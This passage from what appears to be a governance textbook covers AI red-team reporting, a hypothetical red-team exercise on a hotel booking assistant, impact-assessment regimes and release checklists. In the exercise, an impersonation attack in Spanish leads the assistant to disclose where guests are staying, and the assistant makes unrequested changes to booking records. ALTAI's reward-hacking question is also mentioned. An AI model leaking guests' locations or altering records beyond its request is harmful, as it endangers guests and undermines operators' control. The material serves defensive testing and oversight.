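A manager who has to decide on a release needs enough detail to judge what the red team's findings mean. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) asks for an explicit threat model, a systematic test design and a statement of its constraints. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds questions about whether the tested version is the one being released and whether anyone left out earlier runs. Together with the problems described above, these suggest the following contents:

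| Contents | Why the manager needs them |
| --- | --- |
| The version tested, including its instructions, tools and safeguards | A change made the day before release can invalidate the result |
| The attackers imitated, the harms sought and the harms left out | A harm that nobody looked for is still an open question |
| The testers' skills, hours, access and instructions | Ten hours by beginners can't rule out an expert attack |
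| All runs, with the number of attempts for each goal | One success in two attempts is different from one in 2,000 |
| The grading rules and the graders' error rate | A lenient grader makes the system look safer |
| For each finding, the steps, how often it recurs and who could be hurt | Someone else has to be able to reproduce and repair it |
| Repairs, results of new tests and problems still open | The manager is deciding whether to accept what remains |

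The manager should see the working attacks even if the public doesn't. A public version can list what the company has withheld and why.

### Two days with the hotel assistant

Suppose the hotel group has two days and six testers: two security specialists, two receptionists, a Spanish-speaking tour guide and a counsellor who helps people leave violent partners. The organiser first asks each tester privately whether they would rather avoid any subjects, since someone who has been stalked may not want to play a stalker.

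The testers use an isolated copy of the system with invented guests. Each booking contains a unique code word, so a program can detect any disclosure that repeats it, much as in Singapore. The provider also plants five faults without telling the testers. The hotel's operations director agrees in advance that the assistant won't go live with access to bookings if it reveals where a guest is staying.

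| Time | Work |
| --- | --- |
| Day 1, morning | Testers try by hand to get false refunds, collect guests' data and find one particular guest |
| Day 1, afternoon | They exchange goals, then play ordinary guests who are tired, confused or angry |
| Overnight | A program runs 2,000 variations of the most promising conversations |
| Day 2, morning | Two people grade the results separately, and the team repeats each failure 20 times |
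| Day 2, afternoon | The provider makes quick repairs, and the testers attack again |

In the worst finding, the tour guide claims in Spanish to be travelling with a guest and asks where the guest is staying. The assistant names the hotel in seven of 20 repeats, compared with one of 20 when the same message is in English.

The provider adds a written instruction telling the assistant never to reveal a booking to a companion. The original message now fails all 20 times, but three of 20 new versions succeed. The assistant also turns away nine of 100 honest guests, up from two before the change. The provider then proposes a fix in ordinary code that makes the database return only the logged-in guest's own bookings. This works in every language, but it will take a week.

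The testers found four of the five planted faults. They missed one that made the assistant add one guest's complaint to another guest's record, because they read the assistant's replies without checking what it changed. The team therefore compared the database before and after the test conversations, and found two more unwanted changes that nobody had planted.

The report goes to the operations director with the disclosure still unresolved. Under the rule agreed beforehand, the assistant can't access bookings until the provider has fixed it and the testers have attacked the assistant again. In the meantime, the assistant could answer questions about parking and breakfast.

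## Impact assessments in law and standards

An impact assessment is a documented study, done before an AI system is used, of whom the system affects, how, and what the organisation will do about it. It should cover effects such as the cleaners' 200 extra hours of work a month. Some governments require an assessment for certain uses of AI, and organisations that are not required to do one can follow an international standard.

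### Origins in environmental and privacy law

The idea of impact assessments comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a federal agency approves a large project such as a dam, it must describe the likely environmental effects, any unavoidable harm, and the alternatives. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the act prohibits only uninformed decisions, so an agency may still approve a harmful or unwise project.

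Governments later applied the idea to personal data. Since 2002, US law has required federal agencies to assess the effect on privacy before they develop or buy systems that collect personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must describe the planned use, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and choose safeguards.

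An AI impact assessment follows similar steps. For the hotel assistant, part of it might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Describe the system and its setting | It reads bookings, grants early check-in and refunds up to $200, in 50,000 conversations a month |
| Identify the people affected | Guests, cleaners, receptionists, and people whom guests name in chats |
| List benefits and harms | Guests' average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.4 stars; cleaners lose 200 hours a month |
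| Choose measures | Early check-in only for rooms that a cleaner has marked as ready |
| Record | The evidence, the harms that remain, and the name of the manager who accepts them |
| Publish | A summary for guests and staff, without details that would help an attacker |
| Revise | After three months, and whenever the assistant gets a new tool |

The 200-hour figure is on the form only because someone timed the cleaners. A project manager who never left their desk could have written "minor effect on staff", and the form would have looked just as complete.

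### How Canada scores a system

Canada's government converts the answers in its impact assessment into a number. The assessment requirement covers systems that make, or help an official make, an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit. All new federal systems like this have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress and have changed its scoring.

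In the version of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that reduce risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
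| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The project questions cover the reasons for automation and the risk that someone will exploit the system. Under impact, the department rates the effects on people's rights, health and finances, including how long they last and whether they are reversible. The mitigation questions include whom the department consulted, how it checks its data for bias, and how people can challenge a decision.

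If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum (62 of 77 points), the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

Suppose a department plans a system that decides on small grants, and its raw impact score is 95:

95 ÷ 169 = 56%, which is Level III

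If the department also scores 62 for mitigation, it gets the deduction:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%, which is Level II

With 61 points for mitigation, the system would have stayed at Level III. The deduction changes a system's level only if the raw score is just above a boundary. It moves a system from Level III to Level II if the raw score is between about 86 and 99. A system with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III even with a perfect mitigation score, because it is still at 55% after the deduction.

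The level determines what the department must do. The main duties below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and the adopted wording may differ in detail.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice with directions to a published explanation | Notice with directions to a published explanation |
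| Explanation | How the system works in general | Also the reasons for each refusal | Also the reasons for each refusal | Also the reasons for each refusal |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system | How to use and explain the system | Also its technical aspects, repeated regularly | Also its technical aspects, repeated regularly |
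| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The rules on human decisions, and on approval at the top two levels, predate the draft and appear in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

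In the grant example, the 62nd mitigation point therefore allows the system to refuse applicants by itself, whereas with 61 points an official must make each final decision. Relaxing some duties for a department with strong safeguards is reasonable, but the extra point might come from a privacy measure, which does nothing to catch a wrong refusal.

The tool also handles missing information poorly. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to pick the option with the lowest score. Suppose 12 of the 95 points depend on facts about the data that the vendor won't reveal. If the department answers "unknown", its raw score falls to 83, or 49%, and the system is rated Level II without any credit for mitigation. It would be safer to assign the highest score until the answer is known.

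A total score can also hide a severe harm, as can the products in a failure mode and effects analysis. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision and zero elsewhere would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which is Level II. This is unlikely, since a system with severe effects will usually score points for its data and design too, but a department should still look at its worst answers separately.

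### The assessment of a pay assistant

A published assessment shows how much depends on the person who fills in the form. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes an AI assistant for the staff who handle public servants' pay. The assistant gathers the facts of a case, compares them with the pay rules and recommends what to do. Its first task was a backlog of cases more than a year old.

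The department reported a raw impact score of 54 and a mitigation score of 38, apparently from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximums of 126 and 46. With those maximums, the raw score was 43% and the mitigation score was 83%, high enough for the deduction, which lowered the result to about 36%. The assistant was at Level II with or without the deduction.

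Some of the department's answers are odd. It rated the impact on health and well-being as moderate, which added two points of risk, even though the effect it described was beneficial. It explained that less repetitive work would reduce stress among the pay staff. It rated the impact on people's economic interests as "little to no impact" and wrote about efficiency and cost savings. Public servants who have waited more than a year for the correct salary might have rated that impact differently.

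The department also judged that the assistant would not be difficult to interpret or explain, so the question added no points. This may be right, since the assistant shows the steps behind each recommendation. But the department was judging its own project, and others can dispute its answer only because it published it.

### The EU's rules for providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides the work of assessment between the provider and the deployer. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate their size under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must take measures until it can judge the residual risk acceptable, test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and repeat the analysis as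 it learns more from real use.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life or health insurance. In the original wording of the act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* reproduces, the assessment has six parts:

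- how the deployer will use the system in its work
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

The third part must cover everyone the system is likely to affect, not only its users. The deployer sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market and must update them when the facts change. It may save work by reusing an assessment from a similar case or one by the provider, but a provider's assessment can't cover much about the clerks or residents of a particular town.

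*Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) analyses whether the assessment is an adequate safeguard and argues that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 the act identifies.

Nobody yet has to comply with Articles 9 and 27. The duties for most high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Article 27 follows the earlier date because it concerns the listed uses.

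The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, like the one the students in Almendralejo used, from 2 December 2026. It also banned AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. Under a ban, unlike an assessment, the provider can't keep the product on the market by listing benefits and adding safeguards. That makes sense for an app whose main purpose is to cause harm.

A hotel booking assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses, but AI intended for evaluating workers is. Suppose the hotel group opens a hotel in Lisbon, and managers there use the assistant's summaries of guests' complaints to rate the receptionists. The provider will have to follow Article 9 if it offers the assistant for that purpose. The hotel group won't need an Article 27 assessment, because it is a private company and provides no public service. It may need a data protection impact assessment under the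 GDPR, which already applies.

### The US rule for federal agencies

The White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency can't avoid the label just by having a person approve each decision. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis and decisions about who can receive a federal benefit.

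For these uses, an agency must both test the system and complete an impact assessment before deployment. If a vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can send the system questions and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The assessment has seven parts:

| Part | What the agency records |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | The expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now |
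| Data | Where the data came from, and whether the data and the model suit the purpose |
| Impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and planned safeguards |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and what happens after a major change |
| Costs | Direct costs and expected savings |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who did not work on the system |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person who accepts the risk |

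Testing and impact assessment supply different evidence. A test can show that an AI system wrongly rejects 3% of benefit claims. For the assessment, the agency also has to consider how often its staff wrongly reject claims without AI. If they wrongly reject 5%, the system may be an improvement, though the agency should still check whose claims the system wrongly rejects.

The reviewer's comments must reach the person who signs, so that person can't later claim that nobody raised a concern. But the reviewer works for the same agency and may hesitate to criticise a project its leaders want.

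An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of the rule's requirements if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Pilot programmes of limited size and duration are also exempt, although agencies must still follow the rule where practicable and let people opt out where possible. Canada's 2024 draft is stricter about trials because it defines a system as in production once it affects real people, even during user testing. The stricter definition seems better because people can wrongly lose benefits during a pilot too.

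Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, described their progress a month before the deadline. Most had published compliance plans in September and October 2025, but the plans differed widely:

| Agency | Waivers | Process for high-impact AI |
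| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Homeland Security | Not disclosed | Its own framework for identifying high-risk systems |
| General Services Administration | Not disclosed | A safety team reviews possible high-impact uses |
| Department of Labor | None expected | An assessment form that assigns a risk category; the assessment itself does not appear to be public |
| Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | None expected | Still developing its procedure |

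The last of these is a small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C. A mistaken risk score there could affect someone's freedom. Langevin worries that safeguards will depend more on an agency's budget and staff than on the risks of its systems.

A compliance plan states what an agency intends to do, and agencies have a poor record of meeting earlier requirements. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of the actions required of agencies under the main federal AI rules. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required list of their AI uses, even though they demonstrably used machine learning. Agencies may have completed other actions without leaving public evidence, so the true completion rate could be higher.

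### ISO/IEC 42005

Most companies fall outside these rules but can follow ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard on AI impact assessments. One part covers the process, including when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible, who approves it and when to repeat it. It also advises organisations to decide in advance which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review.

Another part describes the document itself, in which the organisation records the system's purpose, data, model and setting, then lists the "relevant interested parties", including people who may never use the system. Daniel Novak, the hotel guest accused of shouting in someone else's chat, would belong on that list. For each group, the organisation considers the benefits and harms, then the measures it will take.

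The standard has a separate section on system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the hotel assistant, a failure might be a search that returns the wrong booking and shows a guest's details to a stranger. The entry would describe what happens to that guest and how the hotel would find out. An entry for foreseeable misuse might describe a guest pasting a medical report into the chat, and how soon the hotel deletes it. The threat profiles for fraud and stalking contain more detail about attackers than such an entry needs, so the hotel group can attach them.

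ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance and has no official score, so a company can't use it to prove that its system is low-risk. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, contains requirements for managing AI, including impact assessments, and auditors can certify a company against it. A certificate is evidence that the company has a process for assessing its systems, but a buyer still has to read the assessment to learn whether the company considered the effects on people such as cleaners.

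### Whether organisations complete and publish assessments

Canadian departments publish impact assessments. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a tool that summarises medical and service records for officials who decide on disability benefits. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) covers an assistant for pay staff and appeared as the department was introducing the assistant.

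Such examples don't show what share of systems has an assessment. Calculating that share would require a full list of the systems the directive covers. Canada has begun a public register of government AI, which officials compiled partly from published assessments and partly from access-to-information requests and answers to Parliament. Researchers could compare the register with the published assessments, although the directive won't cover every system in the register.

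The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges and risks.

### Self-assessment and outside review

In both Canada and the US, the organisation that wants to use a system also assesses it. This is practical because the organisation's staff know the work and can change the design, but they also have a deadline and a reason to prefer a low score.

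Canada's main check is peer review. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first compares the department's answers with the evidence and confirms the impact level. If the answers don't match the evidence, the review stops until the department has dealt with the differences. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, and must give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Because the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work, the guide includes rules on conflicts of interest.

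Peer review starts at Level II, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to land at Level I avoids the review that would have caught the mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise employment insurance work give a raw score of 30, which put the system at Level I. The score may be fair, but nobody outside the department had to check it. If the maximum was 126, as it seems to have been for the pay assistant, three more points would have put it at Level II. The government could fix most of this problem by sending a random tenth of Level I assessments to a reviewer.

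### Late assessments and changes to the design

An assessment has little influence on a finished system. Canada requires one at the start of the design phase and another just before launch. The pay assistant's assessment lists its phase as "design", but it also reports that the tool had cut the time staff spent on one type of case by 22%. A working version existed by then, so the team had probably settled much of the design.

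The EU and US rules require an assessment only before deployment, when the organisation may already have signed a contract. Langevin notes that US agencies and vendors have struggled to decide when during a purchase to do the assessment. Virginia's state government deals with this by splitting the work. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* comes before an agency buys or develops a system, and includes commitments about testing and oversight. The agency examines the vendor during the purchase and, before deployment, writes a plan for carrying out the commitments.

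The same order would have helped the hotel group. Before choosing a provider, it could have listed what the assistant could read, then required in the contract that the database return only the logged-in guest's bookings. Instead, it learned from the red team that it needed this restriction, and now has to wait a week for the repair.

Supporters of impact assessments argue that written assessments change designs, because people notice problems when they have to describe them and managers are more careful about risks they have to sign for. Canada's scoring adds a direct incentive. A department with 58 mitigation points needs four more to get the deduction, so it may add an audit trail or an appeals process it would otherwise have skipped. It may equally choose whichever four points are easiest to earn, or revise its answers until the score is low enough.

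The published assessments can't show whether doing an assessment changes a project. None of them compares similar projects with and without one, and a list of safeguards doesn't show which ones the department had already planned. Canada could get better evidence with little extra work, because departments already complete the questionnaire twice but only have to publish the final version. If they published both, outsiders could see which answers had changed and ask whether the system had changed too. The hotel group can collect similar evidence by keeping the first draft it wrote before choosing a provider and recording every later change to the assistant that the draft prompted.

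## Review checklists and the evidence on whether they help

The hotel group now has an impact assessment, a red-team report and a list of repairs, and someone could easily forget part of them in the week before launch. A checklist guards against that by listing the steps that nobody may skip and making people stop at a fixed point to confirm each one. People still have to use their judgement. For example, a checklist can remind a manager to find out how often staff miss the assistant's mistakes, but the manager has to decide how many missed mistakes are too many.

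The evidence on checklists is better for surgery than for AI, because researchers have counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals adopted surgical checklists.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed the patient's identity and the operation, for example, and checked that no sponge or needle was missing. Everyone in the room gave their name and role.

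Ontario's government then required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used such a list. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months before each hospital adopted its list with three months afterwards:

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario (101 hospitals) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
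| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |

Both improvements in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, and neither change in Ontario was.

### Why the results differed

Gawande, a surgeon whose research team helped develop the checklist, argues in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to distinguish the 9% fall in deaths it measured from chance. A fifth of the operations were on eyes, and patients rarely die from those. Urbach and colleagues reply that more than 200,000 operations were enough to detect an effect as large as the earlier one. Both are right, because the plausible range in Ontario runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a halving but not a modest benefit. If the measured fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three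 months.

The surgical teams may also not have used the list. Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010, but these were their own figures. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who studies patient safety, warned in an editorial on the study that when a checklist is compulsory, "the person responsible for documentation will ensure that all boxes are ticked" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). Gawande cites observations in Britain, where nearly all hospitals reported using the list but staff followed its critical elements in only 9% of cases.

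Data from a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss seem to support this explanation. Staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for the patients in those operations. But staff may have skipped the checklist mostly in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

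Leape thinks Ontario also underestimated the work of introducing a checklist. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he describes the list as a way to make everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient's safety. He contrasts Ontario with a project in 68 Michigan hospitals to prevent catheter infections. Each chief executive there had to sign a letter of commitment, and the teams spent five months on training and data collection before they started. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or something similar.

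A summary of the Ontario study on PSNet, a US government-funded website on patient safety, suggests that checklists may not help where complications are already rare. The overall figures fit this explanation, but they include the roughly 60% of patients who went home the same day. Before checklists were introduced, 1.71% of the patients who stayed in hospital died, slightly more than the 1.5% in the eight hospitals. The studies counted deaths a little differently, but Ontario clearly had room to improve.

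The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and Urbach and colleagues note that people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues also required each hospital to have a local project leader and management support.

Randomised trials have not settled whether surgical checklists help. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two such trials. In an Indian trial with 700 patients, deaths fell but the total complication rate did not. In a Norwegian trial with 4,475 patients, complications fell, but the researchers left out the quarter of operations in which staff had not followed the checklist as planned.

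Checklists therefore probably help when a team uses them to discuss the work and correct what is missing. The Ontario results are a better guide to what happens when an authority requires a checklist and counts the completed forms. That would be the easiest way for a company or government to introduce one for AI.

### What five AI checklists cover

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is the broadest of the five. The European Commission set up the group, which tested an earlier version with companies. ALTAI's questions cover malicious use, over-reliance, workers' loss of skills, and people whom a system affects indirectly. One question, for systems that keep learning while in use, concerns "novel or unusual methods to score well", an early description of reward hacking. But organisations assess themselves, no answer stops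 a release, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list is trustworthy. Gavornik, Podrouzek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, recommend adding an analysis of who is affected, a map of where data goes, and a way to manage risks and countermeasures.

Google's list is older and much narrower. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) presents 28 tests, published when most machine learning at the company made predictions, such as who would click on an advertisement. The tests fall into four groups of seven: data, model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with 6, 5, 5 and 1 scores 1. A high total in one group therefore can't offset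 a low total in another, as it can in Canada's impact assessment. Two tests cover privacy and fairness, but none covers misuse.

The testing step in the US Defense Department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* covers malicious use, human error, threat modelling, poisoned training data and whether users understand the system's outputs. It also calls for testing devices that operate as a swarm both together and separately. It addresses effects on outsiders only through the impact assessment.

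Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with a checklist of processes, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* matches to a US risk framework. Under the checklist, companies should identify the risk they can't remove, check a vendor's claims about accuracy and, where feasible, consult affected communities about what counts as fair. Other items are too vague for a company to fail. For example, few companies would say they don't ensure that development is "for the beneficial outcomes for individuals, society and the environment".

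The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) has four checkpoints. The one between a pilot and full deployment has 56 criteria. Several concern automation bias, one concerns unintended harm during the pilot, and one covers unauthorised access. None covers deliberate misuse by an authorised user.

| Checklist | Misuse | Unintended effects | Third parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
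| ALTAI | Malicious use, attacks, red teaming | Over-reliance, addiction, loss of skills | People indirectly affected, and redress |
| ML Test Score | None | Poor results for some groups, outdated models | Privacy of people in the data |
| Defense Department testing step | Malicious use, attacks, red teaming | Human error, changes in data | Through the impact assessment |
| AI Verify | Attacks on a live system | Feedback loops, remaining risk | Consultation on fairness |
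| Health AI, pilot checkpoint | Unauthorised access only | Automation bias, harm during the pilot | A separate form on who else is affected |

The ML Test Score mostly covers performance, while AI Verify mostly covers process. A hotel group could complete every item in either one without considering the man who is looking for his former partner.

The health checklist has the best form because one person, the reporter, collects the evidence and another, the reviewer, decides whether it is good enough. The coalition illustrates this with two completed items for a model that predicts which children will have severe asthma attacks. For one item, the reporter must confirm that the team compared outcomes across social groups. The reporter writes that outcomes were similar except for Black patients, who had more emergency admissions after discharge at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks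 the criterion as only partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why. On a yes-or-no form, the team could have truthfully answered yes without reporting this difference.

### Research on how AI teams use checklists

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about the 28 tests. No more than 80% of the teams used any one test, even though Google already took software testing seriously. One team discovered a completely untested 1,000-line file of code that prepared the data for its model. Another realised that it could not tell if its worldwide service was failing in a single country.

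A speech team said its system couldn't be biased because it dealt only with sound waves. When the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it hadn't considered this and would look into it. The checklist raised the subject, but the team would have passed that item if nobody had questioned its first answer.

Teams also tended to run the tests that their tools made easy. Many released new models to a small share of users first because their release software supported it. One team without such software tried this once and found it so painful that they vowed never to do it again. Few teams compared the data their model received in training with the data it received in live use. Breck and colleagues consider this comparison perhaps the most important test, and mismatches between the two had caused problems for many teams.

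The interviews are good evidence that a checklist can reveal gaps, but they don't show that teams with higher scores had fewer failures. The people who judged the checklist's usefulness had also written it.

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worried that people would misuse checklists that don't fit their work, so they developed a fairness checklist over several rounds with the kind of people who would use it. The resulting *AI Fairness Checklist* includes a warning about studying groups one at a time. For example, the hotel assistant could approve 90% of refund requests from men, women, English speakers and Spanish speakers alike, but 95% from Spanish-speaking men and only 85% from Spanish-speaking women.

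General-purpose checklists often lack the detail a team needs, and this may be true even of those that practitioners helped to write. For this reason, Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how AI teams adapt a fairness checklist to their own products. Studies of design and adaptation can show whether a checklist makes sense to its users. To find out whether it prevents harm, a company would have to give it to a random half of its product teams and compare what went wrong after release.

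### How to turn a question into a usable item

The questions in earlier sections are prompts for thought, and most would make poor checklist items as they stand. ALTAI, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, includes a typical example: "Did you assess the risk of possible malicious use, misuse or inappropriate use". The hotel group could answer yes after a five-minute conversation or after two days of attacks, even if every attack had succeeded.

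A usable item needs evidence, an owner, a rule for blocking release and an expiry date:

| | Weak item | Strong item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Did you assess the risk of misuse? | Only the logged-in guest can learn a booking's hotel or dates |
| Evidence | A tick | The log of attacks on the release version, in English and Spanish, by people who didn't build it |
| Owner | The project team | The provider's head of engineering, by name |
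| Blocking rule | None | One disclosure keeps the assistant away from bookings |
| Expiry | None | Any change to the model, instructions or database connection, or six months |

It helps to write each checklist item as a statement that is true when there is no problem. In the Coalition for Health AI's list, "yes" is the good answer to the first criterion, whether the pilot represents the whole population, but the bad answer to the second, whether the choice of pilot could unfairly exclude some groups. This switch could easily lead a tired reviewer to tick the wrong box.

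Each checklist item should also contain only one condition. If an item covers safety, bias and privacy together, a team with good plans for only two of them will be tempted to tick it.

If the condition is a number, the team should set it before seeing the results. Breck and colleagues suggest two limits for each group of users, for example an error rate below 5% and a rise of less than one percentage point since the previous release. Suppose the assistant gives Spanish speakers a wrong answer 2% of the time, and each new version raises that rate by 0.9 points. Every new version passes the second limit, but the fourth reaches 5.6% and fails the first. Without the first limit, the error rate could keep rising with each release.

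The expiry date matters more for AI than for most products because the developer may change the model without telling the hotel group. An expired item counts as not met until someone repeats the test.

### The hotel assistant's completed checklist

The hotel group fills in its checklist three days after the red-team exercise. The owners supply the evidence, and an internal auditor with no role in the launch decides on the results:

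| Item | Evidence on file | Owner | If not met | Expires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The release version is the one the testers attacked | The provider changed the instructions after the main tests | Provider's release manager | No release | Any change | **Not met** |
| Only the logged-in guest's bookings are readable | Disclosures in 3 of 20 new attacks after the first repair | Provider's head of engineering | No access to bookings | Database or model change, or 6 months | **Not met** |
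| An invented booking sets off an alarm when anyone opens it | 3 attempts, 3 alarms | Provider's security lead | No access to bookings | Database change, or 3 months | Met |
| The provider can cancel a stolen access key within 10 minutes | Rehearsal took 6 minutes | Provider's security lead | No access to bookings | 6 months | Met |
| The assistant changes only what the guest asked it to change | 2 unwanted changes in the database comparison | Provider's head of engineering | No power to change bookings | Database or model change | **Not met** |
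| Refunds without staff approval total at most $200 per booking | 40 payment tests, some with several chats about one booking | Payments manager | No refunds | Payment code change | Met |
| A late confirmation never causes a second refund | 50 delayed confirmations, no double payments | Payments manager | No refunds | Payment code change | Met |
| Changing the guest's name changes the approval rate by less than 5 points | 1,000 runs for each of 4 names, largest gap 1 point | Reservations manager | No refunds | Model or instruction change | Met |
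| The assistant turns away at most 5 of 100 honest guests | It turned away 9 of 100 | Reservations manager | Staff handle every refusal | Model or instruction change | **Not met** |
| Staff catch at least 15 of 20 wrong recommendations | They caught 9 | Training manager | Staff decide without recommendations | 6 months | **Not met** |
| Every handover reaches staff within 10 minutes | 300 test handovers, all on time | Front office manager | No release | 3 months | Met |
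| Early check-in is only for rooms marked ready | 60 requests, no exceptions | Head of housekeeping | No early check-in | 3 months | Met |
| Chats disappear after 30 days | None left in the database, but nobody checked the backups | Privacy officer | Repair within 30 days of launch | 1 year | **Not met** |
| A person without a booking can get a false record corrected in 5 days | A test caller waited 9 days | Privacy officer | No stored complaints about named people | 6 months | **Not met** |
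| Someone can switch the assistant off within 15 minutes at any hour | Rehearsal at 3 a.m. on a Sunday took 11 minutes | Duty manager | No release | 3 months | Met |

Failing the first item blocks the whole release, even a version that only answers questions about parking. The provider can fix this with little effort by repeating the tests on the final version. Most of the other rules block a single function, so a failed item about refunds doesn't have to delay answers about breakfast. A manager is probably more likely to respect a rule that delays one function than one that stops everything over a minor fault.

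The alarm for invented bookings works, but someone will have to test it again once the provider installs the new database code, which will happen within a week. The item on backups counts as not met because nobody has shown that they contain no old chats. If missing evidence counted as a pass, owners would have a reason not to check.

### How checklists fail

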